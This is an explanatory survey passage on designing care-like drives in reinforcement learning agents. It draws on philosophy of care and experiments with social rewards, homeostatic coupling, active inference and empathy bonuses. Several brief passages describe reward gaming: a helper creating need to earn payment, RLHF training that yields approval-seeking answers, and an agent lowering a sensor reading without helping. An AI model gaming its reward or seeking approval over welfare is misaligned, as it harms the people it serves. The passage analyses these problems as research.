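# Care-like drives in reinforcement learning agents and what they would require

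## What it means for an agent to care

A care-like drive is a motive that makes an agent treat another being's welfare as an end in itself. The term describes what an agent's choices depend on and does not imply that the agent feels anything. Computer scientists design rewards that lead artificial agents to help people or other agents, neuroscientists study how the mammalian brain produces parental behaviour, and philosophers ask what separates concern for a person from conduct that happens to benefit them. Since August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) develops this idea mathematically.

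Suppose two helpers each look after an elderly man at home. Both cook, notice when he has skipped his medicine, and stay late when he is unwell. One does it for the wage and would take any other work that paid equally well. The other does it because the man needs looking after. Someone who watched them for a month might see no difference, because in that month the wage and the man's needs required the same acts. The difference would show if the wage stopped, or if the employer began to pay for visits whether or not the man had eaten. The first helper's concern is instrumental, because the man's welfare matters to her as a means to her pay. Only the second helper has a care-like drive, because her concern is ultimate, meaning that she wants him to do well as an end.

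Real people rarely have such pure motives. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025), in their *Introduction* to an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on caregiving, point out that paid carers often feel altruism towards the people they look after and find meaning in the work. But payment alone can go wrong. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) retells how the economist Joshua Gans gave his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and soon found her force-feeding the boy water. She had worked out how to make him need the toilet, so the payments no longer depended on the needs he would have had anyway.

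### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, s, and chooses an action, a. The environment moves to a new state, and a reward function, the rule that assigns a number to what happens, yields a reward, r. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as large as possible, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

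G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts about 60% as much as the same reward now. Because the agent maximises the discounted sum of all its rewards, it can learn to accept a poor reward now for better ones later.

Researchers call a reward extrinsic when it comes from the task, like points in a game, and intrinsic when the agent generates it internally, like a bonus for reaching an unfamiliar state. The word "intrinsic" can be confusing here because an agent with an intrinsic reward for helping may still have only instrumental concern for the recipient, the one it is meant to care for.

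An agent can end up with a goal that differs from the reward used to train it. An agent that earned high reward for helping may pursue the recipient's welfare, the reward itself, or something else that correlated with both during training.

Caregiving is already a setting for this kind of training. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes an artificial caregiver that learns to talk with a dementia patient played by a second language model. The patient's distress, resistance to care, orientation and safety risk are hidden from the caregiver, which has only the conversation so far and the simulator's notes on the patient's behaviour. Carers of real people similarly have to judge a patient's state from outward signs.

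Balogh proves a small theorem about agents whose reward does not depend on the recipient. Suppose two worlds have the same dynamics, agent reward, inputs and learning rule, and differ only in which outcomes count as harm to the recipient. The agent learns exactly the same behaviour in both, because the harm labels do not enter the calculation. Balogh also ran such an agent in a simulated world where people grow thirsty and ask for water, which the agent must bring within two steps. Although the agent could observe their thirst, it let requests lapse at a rate of 0.354 per step because it had no stake in their need. Balogh notes that the theorem leaves open whether care could arise from richer training. It does establish that some signal must depend on what happens to the recipient.

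A signal of that kind is not yet enough for ultimate concern, as the same toy world shows. Serving a request earns the agent a token of thanks worth 3, while its own task earns some other amount. If neglecting the request carries a penalty c, neglect becomes the better choice once the agent's own task earns more than 3 + c, just as the paid helper stops serving when something pays better. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 only raises that threshold from 13 to 1,003.

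### Care and its neighbours

The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives a careful account of what the second helper has and the first lacks. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), he writes that to care for someone is to desire that person's good both for its own sake and for the person's sake. John Stuart Mill observed that people can come to want money for itself because they associate it with the things it buys. In the same way, someone could come to want a certain person to do well for its own sake, without any concern for the person. That desire would meet Darwall's first condition but not his second. If the person did badly, someone with only this desire would feel frustrated, whereas someone who cared would be sad on the person's behalf.

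Darwall then reverses the definition and uses care to explain welfare: what is good for someone is what one ought to want for them insofar as one cares about them. Darwall acknowledges that this looks circular, but replies that care needs no definition because sympathetic concern is a natural psychological kind that people can identify without one. We explain a wish for someone's good by saying that the wisher cares, never the reverse. This reply is only partly convincing. If caring by definition includes wanting the other person to do well, the circle remains. If it does not, someone could care deeply for another person without wanting them to do well at all, which sounds like a contradiction. The reply is even less useful for an artificial agent, since an engineer cannot point to a ready-made mechanism of concern and has to specify which states of the recipient are good without mentioning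 care.

The part of the idea that carries over to machines fits in a formula. Let an agent rank outcomes by

U = u + wW,

where W is the recipient's welfare, u is everything else the agent pursues, and w is a weight. An agent with a care-like drive has w greater than zero. The paid helper has w = 0, and her u, the pay, happens to rise with W. Hold u fixed and change W, and the carer's ranking of outcomes changes while the paid helper's stays the same. Two cautions go with the formula. A small w is compatible with a great deal of neglect, so having a care-like drive does not mean giving the recipient priority. And W must belong to a particular individual. An agent that only wanted a high number could swap a miserable recipient for one who is easier to please, which is just what Darwall's "for the person's sake" rules out.

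Helping resembles care, but an agent can help without caring. Christian recounts that eighteen-month-old infants will hand an adult an object that is out of reach, but this doesn't establish that they do so out of care. Caring about someone can also require refusing to help them.

Cooperation rests on exchange or a shared goal. *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* (Thomas, Steele and colleagues, 2025) explains that caregiving differs, since a parent may cook for a child for decades and expect no meals in return. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Care as a Distinct Intelligence*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes studies suggesting that four- and five-year-olds take a lack of tit-for-tat as a sign that someone is caring for them.

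Obedience resembles care in that both occur between unequal parties. According to Thomas and colleagues, the party with fewer resources in a dominance relationship puts aside their own goals for those of the stronger. In caregiving, the stronger party takes on the goals or interests of the weaker. An obedient machine can be more capable than its user and still do whatever the user orders, including things that harm the user.

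Cognitive empathy is perceiving another's state, and affective empathy is having one's own state changed by it. Cognitive empathy doesn't require caring about the other person, since swindlers use it to deceive people. Affective empathy gives an onlooker a reason to end her own distress, which she can often do by walking away. Darwall distinguishes empathy from sympathy using the example of a severely depressed woman. Someone who empathises with her imagines how worthless she feels, while someone who sympathises sees that she matters, although she cannot see it herself.

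Of the motives that resemble care, approval-seeking is the most relevant to current AI. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths once praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, so she tipped out the dustpan and swept them up again for more praise. Language models are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Christian describes the result as the response that a focus group would approve of most. Such a response can still be bad for people's welfare if the raters don't notice a harm, or if they like it.

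The Confucian philosopher Mengzi made several of these distinctions in the fourth century BCE. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and that the feeling would not come from a wish for the parents' favour, a wish for fame, or dislike of the child's cries. *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) builds on Mengzi to contrast two ways someone might come to care about a new person. In the first, I ask how I would want others to treat me in your situation, and treat you that way. In the second, I start from someone I already care about, notice that you are like them in the relevant respects, and want for you what I want for them.

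The difference matters because the imaginative route takes self-concern as its model. If I love cherry pie and you loathe it, imagining myself in your place leads me to the wrong dessert unless I also imagine having your tastes, and then it would be simpler to ask what you like. If I imagine being a show poodle, there may be no fact about what "I" would want. There is little evidence on which route motivates people more. Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested ninety written arguments for giving to charity. Readers of the eight that used perspective-taking thought experiments gave an average of $3.29 out of $10, against $3.43 for the others. Readers of six arguments that a coder later classed as extending existing concern gave $3.86, against $3.38 for the others, but this comparison was not planned in advance and is only suggestive.

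Neither route suits a machine as it stands. An artificial agent's own needs, if it has any, may tell it less about human needs than a person's needs tell them about a dog's. Extension requires an existing concern to extend. Mengzi could assume that people are born with one, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

### Wants and welfare

"Doing well" has been standing in for two different things. A person's wants are what they prefer or pursue, and their welfare is what is good for them. The two usually agree, which makes the exceptions easy to neglect. Christian gives two. A compulsive gambler wants to place another bet, and a machine that inferred his goals from his behaviour and adopted them would help him to do it. A small child wants to push a metal object into an electrical socket. Hardly anyone thinks that a caring adult would assist, and Christian lists four grounds on which a carer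 might refuse:

1. The carer has goals of her own, and her wish that the child not be electrocuted overrides the child's wish. Language models that decline to help with building a bomb do so on a communal version of this ground.
2. The carer looks to the recipient's future self, since the adult whom the child becomes will be glad of the refusal.
3. The recipient's own goals conflict, and the carer serves the higher ones.
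4. Some things are good for people whatever they want, and the carer acts on a more objective notion of well-being. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, for example, has shown that wanting and liking are distinct systems in the brain.

The grounds do not cover the same cases. Conflict between goals fits a gambler who has sworn off betting. Gopnik gives a milder example in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, where she scrolls through bad news even though she would rather write her column. It does not fit a toddler at an electrical socket, who has no considered view about electricity. The appeal to a future self works well for the toddler, but a carer also shapes the person who will later pass judgement, and could raise someone to be grateful for almost anything. The appeal to the carer's own goals justifies too much, since a tyrant could make the same appeal. Objective well-being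 handles both of Christian's cases, but the designer has to say what it consists of.

Even a carer with a correct theory of welfare would not be entitled to impose it. Darwall separates care from respect. A parent treats a toddler's dislike of broccoli only as evidence about the child's good, for instance that eating it will be miserable. Once the child is a competent adult, his wishes matter in their own right, and a parent who still considered only his good would be paternalistic. So a friend who thinks someone's habits are unhealthy may still owe it to him not to press too hard. By this standard, the gambler is the harder of the two cases because he is an adult. In an interview with Early Childhood Matters (2025), Gopnik asked whether what someone needs is the same as what they want and, if not, which the carer should give them.

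### Support for later independence

Work in cognitive science suggests a more definite aim for care. In *Computational Principles of Caregiving* (2024), Max Kleiman-Weiner proposes that caring actions maximise the recipient's utility at a later time, when the recipient must act alone. He developed the idea with a two-period model in a 2025 symposium, Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' *The cognitive science of caregiving*. The carer and learner interact in the first period, and the carer is gone in the second. The carer maximises the learner's expected utility in the second period, which depends on what the learner has become able to do, whereas in ordinary models of helping the carer maximises the learner's immediate utility.

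Caring can differ from helping, as when a child is learning to tie shoelaces. A parent who waits while the child fumbles does worse this morning than one who ties them, but better on every later morning when nobody is there to tie them. The model also explains why a good carer lets a child take manageable risks. Kleiman-Weiner distinguishes care from both helping and teaching because care centres on exploration and autonomy that raise the recipient's capacity over time. With old people, the aim shifts to preserving capacity. Computing the best course is generally intractable even in the simplified model, so he looks to approximations, such as rewarding the carer for the learner's power to influence the future.

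Human carers also find the balance hard. At the same symposium, Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard reported on more than 400 American parents of preschool children. The parents often misjudged what their children could do and how much the children would gain from trying, so they took over when they didn't need to.

The proposal is too narrow to be a complete definition of care. Read literally, it would exclude comforting a dying patient, because she has no later period of independence. Christian also holds that true care empowers people to stop needing it, but concedes that hospice care cannot do exactly this. The model also takes the learner's utility as given, so it inherits the problem of the gambler, who might use any new independence to gamble. Gopnik and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as one of three things a carer may aim at, alongside the recipient's objective interests and the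 recipient's own view of them. The proposal does guard against the fault in Gans's scheme, where a helper is rewarded for acts of help and so gains if the recipient stays needy. Under the proposal, she does not gain from this because her reward comes from the recipient's later success without her.

### Four questions for any design

Anyone who sets out to build a care-like drive has to answer four questions.

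1. Whom does the agent care for? Mengzi tells of a king who spared an ox because he could not bear its frightened look, and ordered a sheep, which he had not seen, to die in its place. Machines can be as arbitrary: an agent that Balogh trained on recipients with the names Anna and Béla failed a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases.
2. What about the recipient counts? Wants, welfare and the ability to act alone are all candidates, and an agent that serves one of them can damage another.
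3. How does it become a motive? Some signal has to carry the recipient's condition into the agent's learning, and the resulting concern has to survive when the agent's other goals pay more.
4. How could anyone know that the concern is not a means? The two helpers behaved alike for as long as the wage and the man's needs pointed the same way, so an observer would have to find or create a situation in which they point apart.

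## Making another's reward or need part of the agent's own reward

The most direct way to give a helper a stake in its recipient is to add the recipient's reward to its own. If r_h is the helper's reward at some step and r_r is the recipient's, the helper trains on

R = r_h + w·r_r,

where the weight w sets how much the recipient counts. At w = 1 a point for the recipient is worth as much to the helper as a point for itself. Suppose an act costs the helper c and gains the recipient b. The act pays when wb is larger than c, so the helper has reason to learn it only if w is above c/b. With w = 0.2, a helper will give up one apple to get the recipient six, but not to get it four.

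Making another's reward part of the agent's own uses the formula U = u + wW from the previous section, with reward in place of welfare. The substitution is easy in a simulation because every agent has a reward that the program can copy to another agent. But the substitution also copies any flaws in the recipient's reward. For example, a helper that shares a gambler's reward is rewarded when he places a bet, even if betting harms him.

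Most early experiments used groups of equals, because the researchers wanted to explain how self-interested learners could come to cooperate. Two games recur, and ordinary reinforcement learners do badly at both. Each has five agents that earn a point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so if the agents pick as fast as they can, they strip the orchard permanently.

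In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) advise against the seemingly obvious fix of giving every agent the group's total reward. With a shared reward, an agent collects points for apples that others picked, whether or not it did anything useful, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

### Envy, guilt and the reward angle

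Hughes and colleagues instead borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Agent i, one of N, receives

U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for being behind, as a crude model of envy, and the β term penalises it for being ahead, as a crude model of guilt. Because agents eat at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compared fading running totals of reward instead of the rewards at a single step.

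Guilt worked in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents consistently cleaned the river and the group collected many apples. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped a great deal, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined the others with a beam that takes 50 points from its target and 1 from the sender, and they learned not to overpick. The fines used up much of what the group gained. The benefits disappeared when the penalties arrived late, so the penalties helped partly because they punished overpicking at once, long before the orchard was bare.

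Envy is not a care-like drive, because an envious agent that is behind gains when others lose. In a side experiment, an agent with half as many apples as its neighbour could press a button to remove the neighbour's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it more often than ordinary ones, although this gained them no apples. Guilt is closer to a care-like drive, and guilty agents would press a button that sent their own apples to someone else. But in the simple sum, a guilty agent's w is positive while it is ahead and zero once the other catches up, so it would ignore a recipient in a terrible state if its own state were equally bad.

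McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used an idea from social psychology, social value orientation, which describes how a person likes to see rewards divided. They computed a reward angle, θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward), and penalised each agent for missing a target angle:

U_i = r_i − w·|θ_target − θ|.

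An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one at 45° aims for equal shares, and one at 90° aims for the others to have everything. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. In Cleanup, uniform populations at 0° and 45° earned almost nothing, a uniform population at 90° earned 564, and mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned 1,939. In a variant of Harvest, the uniform population at 90° earned more than the mixed populations, 1,553 against 1,168, but its equality score was only 0.29, where 1 means equal shares, against 0.76 for the mixed populations. Although every agent at 90° preferred the others to eat, some had to eat for the group to earn anything, and a minority specialised in eating and got most of the apples.

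The angle has a drawback as a model of care. It depends only on the ratio of rewards, so the social term rewards a particular division regardless of how much the others receive. One apple each and a hundred apples each give the same 45°. An agent can also move towards a higher target angle by earning less itself, without benefiting anyone.

### Motives that evolved

People designed the equations described so far. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used evolutionary selection to find the social part of the reward. A neural network with only two hidden units computed a bonus from every player's recent rewards, and the program added this bonus to the agent's own reward. Agents learned their policies by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the program copied and mutated the most successful reward networks over a longer timescale.

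The outcome depended on how success was measured. When each agent had its own reward network, partners met at random, and selection favoured high individual scores, the networks evolved to favour selfish behaviour. Agents did no better at Cleanup than agents without a network, and only moderately better at Harvest. Pairing cooperators with each other solved the problem but required a reliable signal of who cooperated. Wang and colleagues then gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and evaluated that network by the group's total score. This worked about as well as the handwritten inequity aversion, even with random partners.

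The two games produced different networks. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights went almost to zero, so the result was close to the simple weighted sum. Wang and colleagues concluded that it was enough to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights grew large with opposite signs, perhaps because an agent there also needs a reason to stop others from overpicking. The Cleanup network spread because it raised group scores, but an agent that had it earned a bonus whenever others did well, whether or not that helped the group. The motive was therefore not instrumental for the agent, even though it evolved because it was useful.

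Later work has mostly combined or inverted these ideas. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines social value orientation with a preference for fairness in one reward-sharing scheme. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) estimates from recorded behaviour what each agent wants for itself and how altruistic it is. The altruism scale runs from −1, for an agent that values harm to others as much as its own welfare, to 1, for an agent that values everyone's welfare equally.

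### When nobody hands over the recipient's reward

All these designs assume that an agent can read the others' rewards, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is rarely possible in real systems. *Inference of Altruism* defends the assumption for individuals who know each other well. That is partly reasonable, but even a close friend can observe only words and expressions, not a numerical reward. The problem is worse when the recipient is human, because people do not have a reward function that a designer could look up.

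*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes the assumption by having each agent judge others by its own experience. The agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what happened next. It then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place. That estimate goes into a standard social term, such as inequity aversion. An agent that spends all its time cleaning may stop getting rewards from apples and forget their value, so the program replays its past rewarded moments. An agent that has just cleaned the river also gets a low estimated reward, although apples will soon grow for it, so one version adds an estimate of future reward.

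In Cleanup and Escape Room, where some agents must pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others can leave, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. With inequity aversion in Cleanup, they earned more in total, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In a Harvest game, agents that saw the true rewards earned a higher total, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

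These results show that cooperation does not require access to private rewards. However, all the agents in the main experiments valued the same things, so each agent's own reward was a good guide to the others'. The method has an agent estimate how much it would like being in another's position. This can mislead the agent when values differ, just as the same reasoning led to the wrong dessert in Schwitzgebel's cherry pie example. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes a similar method for language models, which swaps the names in a conversation so that the model trains on the reward it would have received as the other speaker. Hewson concedes that the model would then assume that people want what it wants, "which will be far from the truth".

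### Need as distance from a set point

Bodily needs offer a more definite quantity to share. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as energy or temperature, within limits that keep an organism alive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of reward on it. The agent has an internal state s and a set point s*, the value at which the state ought to be. A drive D(s), which is never negative, measures how far the state is from the set point, and reward is the reduction of drive:

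r_{t+1} = β(D_t − D_{t+1}),

where β is now a scaling constant. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with reward defined by the satisfaction of physiological needs, seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

Suppose an agent's drive is D = s², where s is its energy level and the set point is 0, and a meal adds 0.1 to s. At s = −0.5, the meal lowers the drive from 0.25 to 0.16, a gain of 0.09. At −0.1, the gain is only 0.01. At the set point, the meal raises the drive by 0.01, so overeating carries a penalty.

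Homeostatic coupling counts part of the recipient's drive as the helper's:

D = D_helper + w·D_recipient.

When this goes into the reward equation, the helper's reward becomes its own drive reduction plus w times the recipient's. This is the same simple weighted sum as before, with relief of need in place of a score. But the helper now gains nothing by feeding a recipient that has had enough. It also can't gain by creating a need, as Gans's daughter did with the water, because it loses reward while the recipient grows hungrier, and a later meal only makes up for that loss, slightly discounted.

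### The food-sharing choice

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man used homeostatic coupling to study what makes an agent share. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) reported the basic experiments, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) added agents that learn to read a partner's expressions.

Their simplest task copies a study of brown capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none. The helper, which they call the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the recipient, or partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy falls to low with probability 0.1 at each step unless the agent gets food, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent remains low for ten steps in a row.

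Yoshida and Man set the drive at −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for a high state and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 for a low one, so that moving between them changes the drive by 2.94. Consider one step in which the helper is high and the recipient is low:

- If the helper eats, it stays high and the recipient stays low, so the expected drive reduction is zero.
- If it passes the food, it runs a 0.1 risk of falling to low, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ 0.29. The recipient rises to high, which is worth w × 2.94 to the helper.

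At w = 0, passing changes the expected drive reduction by −0.29, so the helper should eat. At w = 0.5, the value that Yoshida and Man used, the change is −0.29 + 1.47 ≈ +1.18, so it should pass. The two options are equally good at w ≈ 0.1, the helper's loss of 0.29 divided by the other agent's gain of 2.94. A small weight is enough because a helper whose level is already high gains little from eating.

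With w = 0.5, eating is the better single step in every other combination of states. A low helper should feed itself first, even if the recipient is also low, because the recipient's relief counts only half as much as its own. Sharing in this task therefore falls well short of self-sacrifice.

The rule that ends the episode gives a selfish helper almost no reason to keep the recipient alive. Reward comes only from changes in drive, so once a helper that eats at every step is well fed, it earns zero reward and loses nothing when the episode ends.

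### Four conditions in three tasks

Yoshida and Man trained helpers under four conditions. In the "none" condition, the helper regulated only its own energy. In the "cognitive" condition, it also observed the recipient's energy, but this did not affect its drive. In the "affective" condition, the recipient's drive counted toward the helper's with a weight of w = 0.5, but the helper could not see the recipient's energy. In the "full" condition, the helper could see the recipient's energy and the recipient's drive counted toward its own.

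In the food-sharing task, helpers in the none and cognitive conditions seldom passed food, and episodes stayed short. Affective and full helpers kept both agents supplied. Affective helpers passed food often, whether or not the recipient needed it. This may be because, by the one-step calculation, a high helper that cannot see the recipient does better to pass whenever the chance that the recipient is low exceeds one in nine. After two steps without food, that chance is already 19%. Full helpers matched their passing more closely to the recipient's need, and they passed more often than affective helpers when the recipient was low.

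The second task is a line of five positions, with food at the right end and the recipient confined to the left end. To help, the agent must fetch food, carry it the length of the line without eating it, and hand it over. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with a meal, and the episode ends if either agent's energy goes outside the range from −1 to 1.

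In the third task, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and either can help the other. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it, and rare accidents drop a healthy agent to that level. In one run of the affective condition, an agent collected food, returned to its immobile partner and got it moving again. In both mobile tasks, only agents with coupled drives learned to help.

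### Reading a partner's expressions

These experiments assumed that the helper had access to the recipient's true energy, the same assumption that weakened the earlier social rewards. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent a simulated face. The same fixed, randomly generated network turned each agent's energy into an expression, consisting of five numbers that the other agent could see. The helper trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the recipient's expression. The recipient's drive, estimated from the decoded energy, counted toward the helper's own drive with a weight of w = 0.5.

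This worked in both the food-sharing and the line tasks. For the line task, Yoshida and Man also tested what happened if the decoder kept its random starting values. They varied, too, whether a helper that could observe the recipient received the raw expression or the decoded energy. The scores are the average number of steps for which both agents survived, over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

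| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A recipient that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the cognitive scores are roughly what complete neglect would produce. Training the decoder clearly helped in the full condition, but the benefit is less certain in the affective condition, where the intervals overlap.

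Recipients survived surprisingly long with untrained decoders. Yoshida and Man did not see this in the food-sharing task, and suggest that it has to do with energy being continuous in the line task. One possible mechanism is luck, since a random decoder's output still changes with the recipient's expression. If feeding the recipient happens to lower the resulting drive, the helper will learn to feed it. The very wide intervals would fit a method that works in some runs and fails in others, but Yoshida and Man leave the explanation open.

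The untrained full helper that saw the raw expression is informative here. It had everything it needed to perceive the recipient's state, but its motive ran through a decoder that had learned nothing, and it scored less than half as well as its trained counterpart. What such a helper works to reduce is the decoder's reading, and good perception elsewhere in the network does not correct it. (Whether a helper could lower the reading without helping anyone is a problem for a later section.)

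The method also assumes that the two agents have the same kind of body and face, which may be reasonable for two capuchins. But a machine could not learn what human pain looks like from its own expressions, so it would need other evidence to train a decoder.

### Is it enough to see the need?

Yoshida and Man conclude that perceiving a partner's need does not by itself lead to helping. For the food-sharing task, this was settled before they trained any agent, because their own analysis shows that eating is always best for a helper that regulates only itself, whether or not it can see the recipient. Like Balogh's agent, which could observe people's thirst but had no stake in it, the cognitive helper was never rewarded for helping. Its behaviour confirms that the learning algorithm found the best policy for that reward, but it is not evidence that perceiving need has no effect in people, who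 have other motives that the perception could engage.

The experiments show several things that the algebra does not. Coupled agents learned by trial and error to fetch and carry food, which a favourable sum does not guarantee. Comparing affective and full helpers shows that coupling supplied the motive and observation directed it. The decoder results show that the motive can be based on outward signs. The field task is also a slightly fairer test of observation than the other two, because a partner kept alive might later rescue the agent. Uncoupled agents still did not learn to help, but the benefit may have been too rare and too distant to learn from, so this is weak evidence that observation could never have been enough.

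Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with a small handwritten controller whose every step can be inspected. The controller plans by predicting its own internal state and does not learn by reinforcement. Sanyal states that when coupling is zero, the recipient's state cannot affect the controller's score, so the negative result follows from that architecture.

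In the rebuilt version's one-step sharing task, the helper starts with an energy of 0.55 and the recipient with 0.20. The helper switches from eating to passing only when the coupling weight reaches about 0.91, compared with a break-even weight of 0.1 in Yoshida and Man's task. The threshold is higher because this helper is hungry too. Eating leaves the helper at 0.79 and the recipient at 0.19, while passing leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44. The food adds 0.25 to the energy of whichever agent eats it, so the helper has to weigh the recipient's need almost as heavily as its own before it gives the food away.

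Helping stopped when Sanyal removed the coupling or gave the helper a wrong reading of the recipient's energy, while a sham intervention changed nothing. In a corridor task, a coupling weight of 0.25 was enough for a rescue when energy drained slowly. When it drained faster, no weight up to 1 produced a rescue in the time available.

Sanyal argues that this differs from a bonus for the partner's welfare because the partner's distress enters the helper's internal state before planning and adds no separate term to the objective. In the controller's equations, though, one of the quantities the planner tries to keep low is the helper's own distress plus the weighted distress of the partner, so the objective still includes the partner's welfare indirectly. This matters to an engineer who wants to know which connection to cut, but it doesn't show that the concern is of a different kind.

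A repeated game gives perception a better chance, because in such a game it can pay to understand one's partner. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, used the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The agents follow active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy, a quantity that falls as the agent expects better outcomes or more information. Each agent predicts its partner's next move, and scores its own options by

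G = (1 − λ)·G_self + λ·G_other,

where G_self and G_other are the expected negative payoffs of the two players and λ runs from 0 to 1. Apart from scale, this is the simple sum with w = λ/(1 − λ).

Albarracin and colleagues compared agents that learned about their partners in the same way. In pairs with λ = 0, cooperation never became established, and both players defected in 96% of rounds. In pairs with λ = 0.6, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. This result was less predictable than the one in the food-sharing task, since a selfish player may benefit from cooperating with someone who reciprocates. But most of these agents looked only one step ahead, so they could not plan for reciprocation. When agents with λ = 0.3 looked two steps ahead against a partner that copies the other player's last move, their cooperation rose from 47% to 95%. Their concern for the partner had not changed, but looking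 further ahead had made cooperation more rewarding.

The payoffs also show how a fixed weight can go wrong. Cooperating with a cooperator loses the agent 2 points and gives the partner 3, so it raises the agent's combined reward only when w is above 2/3. Cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 point and gives the partner 4, so it raises that reward when w is above 1/4. Leaving aside noise and later rounds, an agent with w = 0.5 would therefore defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. A high enough weight would make it cooperate with both. In the simulations, an agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner and earned 4.99 points less than that partner in each round. It could learn that its partner was a defector, but because λ was fixed, this gave it no reason to stop cooperating. Between equals this is exploitation, but a parent caring for an infant accepts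 a similarly one-sided exchange, so the prisoner's dilemma is an awkward test of care.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tried not to rely on any account of the recipient's particular goals. Their test is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen into the water inside. An agent in a small grid earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, some of which hold a trapped person, but its task reward does not depend on the vats or the people.

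The agent imagines many reward functions with random values and learns from its own movements how much each situation would be worth under each of them. It can fall into a vat itself, after which it is stuck until the episode ends, so it learns that a vat is a bad place to be under most goals. Tong and colleagues then have it value the trapped person's position in the same way. The empathy bonus for an action a is

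R_emp = average over i of [Q_i(s_other, a) − Q_i(s_other, ∅)],

where Q_i is the learned value under the i-th imagined reward function, s_other is the situation from the other's position, and ∅ means doing nothing. A separate penalty discourages actions that make the agent's own imagined prospects worse, so that it avoids breaking vats for no reason.

With the task reward alone, the agent freed the trapped person in 98.7% of recent episodes when the vat stood on the shortest path to the goal, but never when Tong and colleagues moved the vat to the side. The agent could see the whole grid in both layouts, and the apparent rescues were a by-product of taking the shortest path. With the empathy bonus, it made the detour and freed the person in 99.8% of episodes. Agents using Empathy DQN, an older method that evaluates another's situation in terms of the agent's own task, rescued people mainly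 when they were close to the agent's route.

Using imagined goals avoids assuming that the recipient wants what the helper wants. It still assumes that both can move through the world in the same way, and the trapped person in these grids never acts. Because the goals are random, the bonus also contains no information about what this person is trying to do. The bonus is high when someone could reach many places and low when they are stuck, so in effect it rewards the agent for restoring people's options.

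## Rewarding an agent for another's power to act

Tong and colleagues' empathy bonus favoured people's options only indirectly, through imagined goals. Related work rewards a helper directly for what its recipient can do. Such a helper can unlock a door that leads to the kitchen, the garden and the street without knowing which one the person wants to reach.

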